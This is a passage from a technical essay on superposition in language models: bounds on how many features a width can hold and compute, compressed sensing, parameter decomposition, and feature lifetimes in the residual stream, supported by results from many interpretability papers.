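A width proportional to *k*² ln *M* is enough to keep the error in each reading within a tolerance ε. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*, then *k* active features can add an error of at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε to any reading, even if all their errors have the same sign. Putting μ = ε/*k* into the packing formula gives a width of 4*k*² ln *M*/ε². At width 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.5, this simple construction guarantees readings within tolerance for only 4 active features out of a million, or 3 out of a billion.

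The lower bound is harder to prove because a readout doesn't have to lie along its feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions in a plane are not perpendicular. A readout perpendicular to the "happy" direction still recovers "cat" perfectly, and one perpendicular to the "cat" direction recovers "happy". They also construct large dictionaries in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and linear readouts still work. Only the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction has to be small, so showing that some directions must lie close together would not prove the bound. Their proof instead assumes that the width is too small and derives a contradiction.

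1. Build a table with *M* rows and *M* columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the response of readout *i* when only feature *j* is active, with value 1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1.
2. Every entry is an inner product of two *d*-dimensional vectors, so the rank of the table (the number of its rows that are linearly independent) is at most *d*. The mathematician Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/*k* in size.
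3. One bad pair is not enough for a contradiction, so apply the same result to every group of *M*/(4*k* + 1) features. Each group contains at least one pair that interferes.
4. Draw a line between every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that a network in which every group of that size contains a line must have a great many lines. At least one readout must then respond too strongly to 2*k* other features.
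5. Of those 2*k* responses, at least *k* have the same sign. Activate those *k* features together, and the error exceeds *k* × ε/*k* = ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readouts work on every combination.

The necessary width grows with *k* in the same way when features are only on or off, and when the reader adds a bias and applies an increasing function such as the one in an MLP neuron.

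Step 5 also shows why the worst case needs so much more width than the random one. The proof selects *k* features whose errors all have the same sign, so the total error is proportional to *k*. With overlaps of about 1/√*d*, the total is about *k*/√*d*, and keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires a width proportional to *k*². When the active features have no special relation to the readout, positive and negative errors partly cancel and the total is only about √(*k*/*d*), so a width proportional to *k* is enough.

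A random dictionary contains such bad combinations as well. In a dictionary of a million features at width 4,096, the eight features that overlap most with a typical silent feature have inner products of about 0.07 each with it. Activating those eight together gives the silent feature a reading of about 0.56, whereas eight features chosen at random would typically produce an error of about 0.04. Ordinary text is unlikely to activate the worst eight by chance, because there are about 2.5 × 10⁴³ ways to choose eight features from a million, but an attacker might look for them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* describes how a crafted input can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

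The estimate proportional to *k* is the better starting point because a language model has to work on the texts it processes rather than on every conceivable set of features. How good the estimate is depends on whether the features in real text behave as if they had been chosen independently of their directions.

### Decoders that are not linear

A decoder that considers all the features together can do better than a linear readout. The theory of *compressed sensing*, which deals with reconstructing signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order *k* ln(*M*/*k*) can be enough to recover every combination of at most *k* active features exactly. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed vector, the decoder selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

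The guarantee holds only if the decoder knows all the feature directions, the vector contains no noise, and the directions meet a stronger requirement than each pair being well separated. Random directions meet this last requirement with high probability. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so it does not give a definite value of *k*. If the constant were 2, for example, a width of 4,096 and a million features would allow about 246 features to be active at once.

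No decoder can do much better when each coordinate carries a limited amount of information. Specifying which *k* of *M* features are active takes roughly *k* log₂(*M*/*k*) bits, which the *d* coordinates must supply together. *Measurement Complexity of Quantum Compressed Sensing* (2026) derives the resulting minimum width, of order *k* log(*M*/*k*), for any algorithm that identifies the active features.

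A nonlinear decoder reduces the required width from nearly *k*² to about *k* when the guarantee must hold for every combination. The gain is much smaller for typical combinations of random directions, because linear readouts already need only a width proportional to *k*. It is an open question whether language models use such decoders. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding algorithms of this kind, though this would take several layers. A component that uses a feature directly from the residual stream still begins with an inner product.

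These works use conflicting symbols for the same three quantities:

| Work | Width (*d*) | Layer dictionary (*M*) | Active features (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | d | m | k |
| Vompa | d | m | k |
| Thomas and colleagues | d | m | s |
| Shi and colleagues | m | d | k |
| *Measurement Complexity of Quantum Compressed Sensing* | M | N | K |

### Directions that cancel

Compressed sensing needs the extra requirement because directions can be well separated in pairs and still cancel as a group. The three arrows at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they cancel whenever all three features have the same value. These cases all produce the zero vector, so no decoder, linear or not, can tell them apart.

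If values can be negative, two active features are enough for a collision. The first two arrows sum to the negative of the third, so setting features 1 and 2 to 1 produces the same vector as setting feature 3 to −1.

Directions can cancel even when they are almost perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 directions can be arranged so that every pair has an inner product of −1/*d*. In a plane, this gives the three arrows. At width 4,096, it gives 4,097 directions that are about 90.01 degrees apart and sum to zero. When only *k* of them are active, the readout of an inactive feature is −*k*/4,096, so 37 active features cause an error of less than 0.01. Cancellation becomes a problem here only when a large share of the features are active together.

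The condition that rules out collisions therefore concerns groups of directions rather than pairs. If two different combinations, each with at most *k* active features, produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* features that sums to zero. A decoder can recover every combination only if no group of 2*k* directions can cancel in this way. Compressed sensing usually assumes a stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*, under which small groups of directions behave almost as if perpendicular.

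### What changes in real text

Features in real text don't occur independently, and training can adapt their directions to the combinations that occur. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fairly small set of features with human ratings and gives evidence that models align the directions of related features instead of keeping them perpendicular. Errors from related features may then all have the same sign and add up. If ten active features each overlap by 0.05 with a related silent feature, its reading will be 0.5, whereas ten random directions at width 4,096 would typically produce an error of about 0.05.

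Overlap can also help. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so if their directions partly agree, each strengthens the reading of the other. Vompa points out that this overlap may cause errors in an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July", where the model must represent one without the other. A model can also reduce errors by giving large overlaps only to features that rarely occur together, since overlap with an inactive feature is harmless. Correlations can raise or lower the workable *k*, depending on how training arranged the directions.

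Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether models make more mistakes when combining concepts whose directions are close together. They estimated one or more directions for each concept in a task and computed how much the concepts in each combination overlap, without running the model on that combination. In toy models of width 64 that carried out commands built from words such as "jump" and "twice", accuracy was lowest on the combinations with the most overlap and rose almost steadily as they added combinations with less. In large language models, overlap also predicted errors on questions that chain several facts and on factual questions in different languages.

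This evidence is a correlation, and concepts with close directions might also be ones that the model learned poorly for some other reason. The directions also came from averaged or otherwise processed activations, not from verified features. In the large models, Lu and colleagues first had to subtract the average activation of each group of similar prompts, because the raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt. Still, the measure they used suits the problem better than the largest overlap in the whole dictionary would, because it adds up overlaps only among the features that matter for a given combination.

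The calculation also changes when features have unequal strengths, because the error in a reading has a variance of (f₁² + f₂² + …)/*d*, where the sum covers the values of the other active features. One feature with value 6 therefore causes as much error as 36 features with value 1, which is close to the limit of 37 at width 4,096. A hundred features with value 0.1 cause as much error as one with value 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss all of them. A threshold works only if it lies above the largest false reading and below the smallest true one. Rescaling the whole vector, as a transformer's normalisation steps do, doesn't help because it changes the signal and the error by the same factor.

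Strong features are easier to handle one at a time. Matching pursuit finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats the search on what is left. Vompa compared this method with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, allowing each 32 latents per vector, on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, where a few latents were much stronger than the rest. Replacing the activations with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for matching pursuit. The test used one layer and a collection of simple stories, but it suggests that a single round of linear readouts misses weaker latents because strong ones interfere.

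Rounding to 16 bits barely reduces the number of features that can be active at once. It adds noise to every coordinate, and this noise and the interference must together stay within the tolerance. If the rounding errors are independent, noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate uses up as much of the tolerance as *d*σ² active features. A common 16-bit format rounds each coordinate by at most 0.4%, which in the idealised case with 37 active features at width 4,096 lowers the limit by less than a thousandth of one feature. Hyperdimensional computing often stores only one bit per coordinate, as Thomas and colleagues note. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate, with a suitably rescaled threshold, would lower the idealised *k* from 37 to about 24.

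Specifying which 37 of a million features are active takes about 594 bits, and the vector has 65,536. In the idealised case, reading features by fixed inner products limits *k*, not the amount of information the vector can hold.

### One layer at a time

Every formula above uses *M*, the dictionary size at one layer, and none limits the stock, *N*. A feature that appears only at layer 20 has no direction at layer 12, so it cannot interfere or produce a false reading there. In the hypothetical model with 30 layers and 100,000 separate features in each, *N* is 3 million, but the idealised limit at width 4,096 is 44 active features at each layer. Using *N* instead of *M* in the formula would wrongly give 34. Adding 30 more such layers would double *N* but leave the limit at 44.

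The limit applies to all the active features at a site, and not only to the simultaneous load.

The formulas require all *M* readings to be right at once, which may be more accuracy than the next layer needs. An MLP at width 4,096 typically has 16,384 neurons, each of which computes one inner product. If each neuron read a single feature and only those 16,384 readings had to be right, the idealised limit would be about 53 active features, regardless of the dictionary's size.

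## How many new features a layer can compute

A layer also has to combine the features it receives into new ones, which takes far more of the network than holding their values does.

Suppose the vector at a site holds two features, "the previous word is Eiffel" and "this word is Tower", each with value 0 or 1. A later layer needs their AND, a third feature that is 1 only when both are present. No linear readout can compute it, because a linear readout's response to the pair is the sum of its responses to each feature. If it gives 0 when either feature is present alone, it also gives 0 when both are present. The neuron with a bias of −1 described earlier can compute the AND because it sets negative results to zero, which is a nonlinear step.

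The vector must also hold the two values accurately. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that, in some cases, a cut-off on a linear readout can detect each of two features, but no MLP layer can make their AND detectable in the same way. They therefore require every readout to be within a small error ε of the true value on every permitted input.

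### Every pair from shared neurons

The standard test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of *m* yes-or-no inputs when only a few inputs are active at once. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron for each. Hänni and colleagues share the neurons instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active.
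3. To read the AND of inputs A and B, average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given input with a probability of one in ten. About 100 neurons are connected to both A and B, and about 10 of those are also connected to a third input, C. The average over the 100 neurons depends on which inputs are active:

| Active inputs | Typical reading for "A and B" |
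|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 |
| A and C | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, so 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 499,500. The method works only when few inputs are active. If A is active and B is not, every other active input adds about 0.1 to the false reading. With six inputs active, about half of such pairs would be misread. The number of active outputs also grows quickly, since ten active inputs make 45 pairs true at once.

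For a fixed number of active inputs, the proof needs a number of neurons of order (log *m*)⁸/ε². This grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is no guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs (log₂ *m*)⁸ is already about 25 billion. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer must first read them with some error, and the neuron count rises to order √*m*, ignoring logarithms. (The paper's abstract gives a weaker figure, *m*^(2/3).)

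Hänni and colleagues also prove that even a network with random weights makes all the ANDs readable if it is wide enough. Finding the AND of two features in a model's activations therefore does not show that training put it there, or that any later layer uses it. Counting every readable combination would inflate *N* enormously.

In *Compressed Computation* (2025), small networks trained on the all-pairs problem learned a dense circuit that reduces the error by spreading each AND over as many neurons as possible.

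Chaining such layers is harder because the errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues add layers that round the values back towards 0 and 1, and argue that a deep network with *n* neurons per layer can then imitate a logical circuit about *n*^1.5 wide, on all but a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that their argument is a proof sketch.

### A limit from counting

The all-pairs problem is a single fixed task. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how large a network must be if its weights must be able to specify any task in a large family. One such family has a task for every ordered list of *m*′ pairs, and the network must output the AND of each pair on the list. Their lower bounds for this family are of order *m*′ log *m*′ parameters and √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons, so *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log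 *n* features.

For a network that makes no errors, the proof takes four steps.

1. Count the tasks. Four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered lists of three. In general there are at least *m*′! lists (*m*′ factorial, the number of ways to order *m*′ items).
2. The architecture is the same for every task, so only the parameters can determine which one the network performs. Since *b* bits have 2^*b* settings, *b* must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks. The 120 lists need at least 7 bits.
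3. The logarithm of *m*′! grows like *m*′ log *m*′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast.
4. A layer in which *n* neurons each read *n* numbers has *n*² weights. With a fixed number of such layers, *n*² must be at least of order *m*′ log *m*′.

The bound stays at the same order if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. In this case, Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ on so many inputs that no single setting of the parameters could compute two of them within the allowed error. The argument makes no assumption about the activation function or the wiring. It also covers permutations, in which the network only has to copy its inputs into a different order. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven bound is weaker.

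As Shi and colleagues stress, this limit applies to a network that can perform any task in the family and not to a single specialised function. Hänni and colleagues' result for superposed inputs is therefore consistent with it, even though they compute about *m*²/2 features with roughly √*m* neurons, which is of order *n*⁴ features from *n* neurons. Computing every pair is one task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

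A language model probably needs both features that follow a general rule and features that it has to memorize. Nothing about the words "Eiffel" and "Tower" makes their combination more important than "Eiffel" and "Bridge", so the weights must store which combinations matter. Features that follow a general rule may not be subject to the limit.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any list of ANDs without error using of order √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons, provided that at most two inputs are active. The simplest part of the network assigns each output its own random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to them. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the neuron count by a factor of order *v*2^*v* log *m*. This factor is 1,280 times as large for ten active inputs as for two, although nobody has shown that every construction needs such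 a large increase.

### From width to parameters

Merely representing *m*′ features takes a width of order log *m*′, as the packing argument showed. Doubling the width therefore has very different effects on holding features and computing them. For a change from 4,096 to 8,192, the unknown constants cancel:

| Quantity | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|
| Directions guaranteed to fit with a given overlap | Squared |
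| Largest number of freely chosen features a layer can compute | Multiplied by about 3.7 |
| Active features readable by fixed inner products, with the same dictionary | Doubled |

Doubling *n* from 4,096 to 8,192 multiplies *n*² by 4 and log *n* by 13/12, so *n*²/log *n* grows by a factor of about 3.7. This is growth in the upper limit, which a trained model may not come close to. Adler and Shavit don't give the constant needed to calculate that limit for a particular model.

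The counting argument also applies to a whole network, because it depends on the total length of the parameters, not how they are arranged in layers. If the weights must specify each feature separately, the stock of features *N* is at most on the order of the number of parameters, and lower by a logarithmic factor when the features can be any of a large family. Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width doubles the parameters and roughly doubles this limit, but doesn't change the limit on features active at once.

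The ceiling counts features the network could compute on some input, and any one input uses only a few of those computations.

### How many weight components one input uses

*Parameter decomposition* tries to measure how few computations an input needs. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which typically reads along one direction and writes along another. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. They are trained to add up to the original weights and to let each input be processed with as few of them as possible.

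*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the method on toy models whose correct decomposition is known. In one model, where 40 features share 10 dimensions, the method found pieces that matched the 40 feature directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Only two of those 40 pieces are needed for an input with two active features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method requires. It trains a small network to predict which pieces are needed for an input, then removes random amounts of the others to check that the output stays the same.

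In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this to a small language model with four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. They tested random removals and also searched for the removals that would do the most damage. They allowed 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and training left 9,972 in use.

| Layer | Pieces in use on some input | Average needed at one token position | Share |
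|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205 | 2.1% |

The 205 pieces are computations spread over four layers, so their number is not *k*, which counts features in one vector. They also don't account for everything the model does. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as needed, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. By searching long enough, they also found combinations of pieces marked as unneeded whose removal severely degraded the output.

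One piece can contain several computations, so the total of 9,972 is also not the number of computations the model has learned. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction by Gibson in which 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons without error because only one circuit runs at a time. Each group of eight circuits adds up to a single piece of the permitted form, so a decomposition could report eight pieces where there are 64 computations. Bushnaq's team added a penalty against such merging after seeing signs of it in some decompositions.

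They found an average of about 416 pieces per matrix, fewer than the 768 dimensions each matrix reads or writes, so their result also isn't evidence that the language model computes more functions than it has room for.

In larger models, researchers have so far set the number of active pieces in advance, so that number doesn't measure how many pieces the model needs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices from models up to Qwen-3-8B into as many as 36,864 pieces, and before training they set the average number active per token to 32.

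### The compressed-computation dispute

A designed network shows that neurons can be shared in this way, but training may not produce such solutions. In the main test case, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 ReLU functions, each of which sets one input to zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that each neuron was helping to compute more than one function. The paper called this *compressed computation* because computation in superposition should depend on sparse inputs, and this solution might not.

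Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an artifact of the set-up, in which the inputs entered the residual stream along slightly overlapping random directions. Algebraically, this added small amounts of the other inputs to each target, so the network had to learn that mixture as well as the ReLU of each input. Without the mixture, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that ignores half the functions. A network trained with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the original network worked, but its low error was no longer good evidence of shared computation.

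A change in the training objective produced a much clearer case. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixture and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. With squared error, one error of 1 gives a lower loss than two errors of 0.8 (1 against 1.28). With the fourth power, the two smaller errors give the lower loss (0.82 against 1), so neglecting a function completely is heavily penalised.

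With squared error, the network still learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. With fourth-power error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve functions, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The best solution without sharing had about 26 times the fourth-power error. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activation values onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the other function in every pair they tested. Sharing neurons reduced the outputs to about 81% of their correct size.

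*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found a similar dependence on the training objective in 400 small networks. Training on the fourth power of the error kept average interference within 0.02% of its theoretical minimum, while training on squared error left it at 19 to 32 times that minimum.

Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the task and the objective. Language models minimise cross-entropy, which neither of these comparisons used. If language models' features didn't share neurons, the maximum number of features their MLPs could compute would fall from the order of their parameter count to the order of their neuron count. The 67-million-parameter model has about 28 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables and 12,288 neurons.

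At least some features probably share neurons, at least when the model recalls facts, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored facts about far more people than they had neurons.

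## How long a feature stays in the residual stream

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. If layers only added new features, the number active at a site would rise with depth, and so would interference. The number of features the stream must carry at once depends on how long each one is needed and how much of it remains afterwards.

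### How a feature stops mattering

A later component can erase a feature by writing its negative. If a feature with direction w has value *f*, the component reads *f* from the stream and adds −*f*w, which cancels the original *f*w.

Even if no component erases a feature, later writes may reduce its share of the residual stream. Most current transformers normalise the vector to a standard size before each component reads it, so as later writes make the vector larger, a feature that keeps its original strength makes up less and less of what later components read.

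A feature can also stay at full strength even though no later layer reads it, like the request in the Eiffel Tower prompt once attention has retrieved "Paris". Or a layer may copy the feature's value to a new direction, so that later layers read the copy.

| What happens to the feature | Does it still count toward the load? | What happens to its interference? |
|---|---|---|
| A later component writes its negative | No | It disappears |
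| Later writes outgrow it | Yes, if a later component still reads it | It shrinks relative to newer, stronger features |
| No later component reads it | No | It stays |
| A layer copies it to a new direction | Yes, through the copy | Both copies interfere, unless a component erases the old one |

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 64 layers and a width of 4,096. At a given position, every layer writes 20 new features with value 1, and only the next four layers use them. The residual stream must carry about 4 × 20 = 80 features at once, although the layers write 1,280 in all.

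If the model erases each feature after its last use, about 80 are active at a time, and the typical reading error √(*k*/*d*) is about 0.14. A linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 would then mistake about one inactive feature in 5,800 for an active one. If the model erases nothing, all 1,280 are active after the last layer, the error is about 0.56, and the same readout would mistake nearly one inactive feature in five for an active one.

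With erasure, each layer after the first few has to cancel 20 old features as well as write 20 new ones, but the cancelling needn't be exact. Interference depends on the squares of the feature values, so 1,200 old features left at 12% of their strength interfere only as much as 17 at full strength, and raise the error from 0.14 to 0.15.

A clumsier solution is for each layer to write more strongly than the one before, so that old features become weaker by comparison. An increase of about 15% per layer would keep the error at 0.14 of the newest features' strength. But a feature in its fourth layer of use would have only 65% of that strength, so the error would be 0.22 of the feature's own strength. Layer 64 would also have to write more than 8,000 times as strongly as layer 1.

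### Whether later writes outgrow earlier ones

If each of *L* layers adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, their sum typically has length √*L*. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to estimate how large a layer's output must be to overwrite what is already in the stream. After 64 layers, the output would need a length of about 8.

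Contributions that all point the same way would add up to a length of 64. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that length can grow roughly linearly with depth early in training, when the layers' outputs still point close to the direction of the token's embedding. In its experiments, the vectors in standard networks grew up to 120 times as long as those in matching networks that used the paper's alternative design. Length alone is a poor guide to the number of features, since a long vector may hold many features or a few very strong ones.

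Without erasure, the interference on new features levels off only if each layer's output grows as fast as the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the lengths of both in Llama 3.1 70B. The stream grew rapidly, while the attention and MLP outputs grew more slowly until the last few layers. The model could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this. Judging by length, old content builds up faster than new writes can outweigh it in most of the model.

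In one recent architecture, layers don't need to erase old features or outgrow them. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team in which each layer reads a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. Each layer computes the weights by comparing those outputs with a query learned in training. A layer can give an earlier output almost no weight even if a later layer still uses it. But it can't drop one feature and keep another from the same output, and the model has to store all the earlier outputs at each position. A version that stores less uses the plain sum of the outputs within each block of layers.

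### Components that erase

Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure in MLP weights. They also had reason to expect it because a model has many more neurons and attention-head outputs than residual dimensions, so space in the stream should be in high demand.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for such components in a four-layer language model of width 512. They measured how much of a component's output b remained in the stream h with the ratio (h·b)/(b·b), which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing remains along its direction.

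On 300 random samples of training text, one attention head in the first layer stood out because its ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 in the attention part of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 91% of the first-layer head's output in the median case. To test whether this cancellation depended on that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the output from the vectors whose content the six heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads receiving the output they removed.

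This is good evidence for erasure, but it comes from one head in one small model, and it concerns the head's whole output instead of a single feature. The same experiment shows how erasure can mislead researchers. Before the last word of "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the bottom", the first-layer head seemed to push the prediction towards "bottom". The apparent effect was just as large when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, because the standard calculation of a component's direct effect ignores what later heads cancel.

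Some outputs stay in the stream after their last use. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small two-layer transformers that sort lists. Once the first MLP had read the first attention output, that output could generally be removed from the stream without spoiling the answer, though some of the trained networks failed tests of this kind. In the others, the attention output was still active and interfering, but it no longer counted toward the load.

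### The pieces of a word

Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Once the model has recognised the word, it has little further use for the pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the pieces disappear from the residual stream.

They trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, on 428,000 tokens of text to identify a token from the vector at its own position or at a nearby one, with separate probes for every layer. They then applied the probes to factual prompts that the model answers correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. At the last token of a subject's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it.

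The first and middle tokens of names and the other tokens in the prompts did not show this drop. It did appear at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether these names were rarer in the probes' training data, and found that names and other phrases were about equally rare there.

Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add a subject's attributes at this same position, so information about meaning seems to replace information about spelling. A failed probe can't confirm this, because it shows only that one fixed readout has stopped working. The new attributes may have made the token's direction too hard to detect, the information may have moved to a direction that a probe trained on all kinds of tokens doesn't read, or some component may have cancelled the token's direction, which is the only one of the three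 that would free all the room it took up.

The drop is also an unreliable sign that the model treats a phrase as a unit. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract such phrases from 500 Wikipedia articles. With Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 phrases were multi-token words or named entities. With Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 were, and the list included phrases such as "by per capita income".

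### One dictionary for all layers

Probes test for properties that the researcher chose in advance. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) follows features without choosing them first, using a single sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors from every layer of a model. Each latent has the same direction at all layers, so researchers can see at which layers it switches on and off. The main experiments used open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the autoencoder kept the 32 strongest latents for each vector.

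Lawson and colleagues found that on a given token, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and that this layer varied from token to token. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. The researchers had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

The variance of the layer number at which a latent is active measures how widely its activity spreads across layers. Across all tokens, the variance for a single latent averaged 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents pooled together. On a single token, a latent's variance was about 1% to 10% of its variance across all tokens.

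Even a small percentage here can correspond to activity across several layers. In a 24-layer model, a latent equally active at every layer has a variance of about 48. If a typical latent's variance across all tokens is 80% of that, or about 38, and its variance on a single token is 5% of 38, then its single-token variance is about 1.9, roughly that of an unbroken run of five layers. Most latents were active at only one layer on the example prompt, so the average probably combines many very short runs with some long ones.

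The method makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. If a feature's direction drifts, the autoencoder represents it with a different latent. A feature that slips from 30th to 35th place in strength can also seem to vanish, because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest latents. Lawson and colleagues partly corrected for drift by first translating each layer's vectors into coordinates closer to those of the last layer. Latents then lasted somewhat longer on individual prompts, but the overall pattern was similar.

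### Features that change direction

A *crosscoder* can follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. At each position, it computes one value per latent from the vectors of all layers, and it gives each latent a separate direction at every layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 ordinary autoencoders, one per layer. They call the results preliminary.

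For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder achieved a better combination of accuracy and sparsity, so the layers must share much of their content. In a random sample of 50 latents, most were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Some faded abruptly, but more faded gradually, and many remained fairly strong at most or all of the 18 layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but still drifted substantially, even where the latent stayed strong.

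Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers and varied the window's length from one layer to the whole model. Results improved fairly steadily as the window grew, with no natural cut-off, which suggests that feature lifetimes vary widely. If most features lasted about four layers, as in the worked example, the gains should have levelled off beyond that length.

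Another of their crosscoders compared the stream just before an MLP with the MLP's output. Some latents appeared only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. The shared latents' directions in the stream were only weakly related to their directions in the output, so MLPs seem to relay many features along new directions. The result doesn't show whether anything removes the old copies, and if nothing does, relaying a feature takes up extra room.

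Crosscoders have the opposite bias from a single shared dictionary. A latent has one value per position for all layers, so an active latent counts as present at every layer where it has a direction. A crosscoder therefore can't show that a feature ended at layer 6 in one text and layer 15 in another. It may also merge an early feature with a different late one if they occur on the same inputs. The sparsity penalty partly offsets this bias by counting a latent's strength at each layer separately. The penalty for a latent equally strong at 16 layers is 16 times that for a latent with the same strength at only one layer. Under another penalty that Lindsey and colleagues considered, it would be only four times as large.

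### Matching features between layers

Researchers can also train a separate autoencoder for each layer and match latents whose directions are similar. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites 2024 work on such matches, which found that most residual-stream features change relatively little between layers. One matching method pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one at another, even if it has no real counterpart there, so the number of pairs alone is not evidence of persistence.

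Latents with similar directions seem to have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated descriptions of matched latents. The average similarity of the descriptions was 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs whose directions had little similarity. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. This supports using direction to recognise the same feature at another layer, but the comparison doesn't measure how long that feature stays active on a given token.

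*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found very short feature lifetimes in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, by matching autoencoder latents across its 18 layers. Only 2% to 3% of latents at any layer matched one at the next, and 98.2% of those at the first layer lasted at most three layers. These numbers may not apply to language models. Matching also tends to understate persistence, because autoencoder training is partly random and two runs can divide the same content differently.

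Training for correspondence between layers removes some of that randomness. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained the latents at each layer to predict those at the next. In eight language models, they found closer correspondence between adjacent layers than with comparable methods. But the training objective rewards this correspondence, so the result is weak evidence about how long the models' own features last. Their tests, in which they removed latents, give some independent support for the links between layers.

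### A sum worked out across layers

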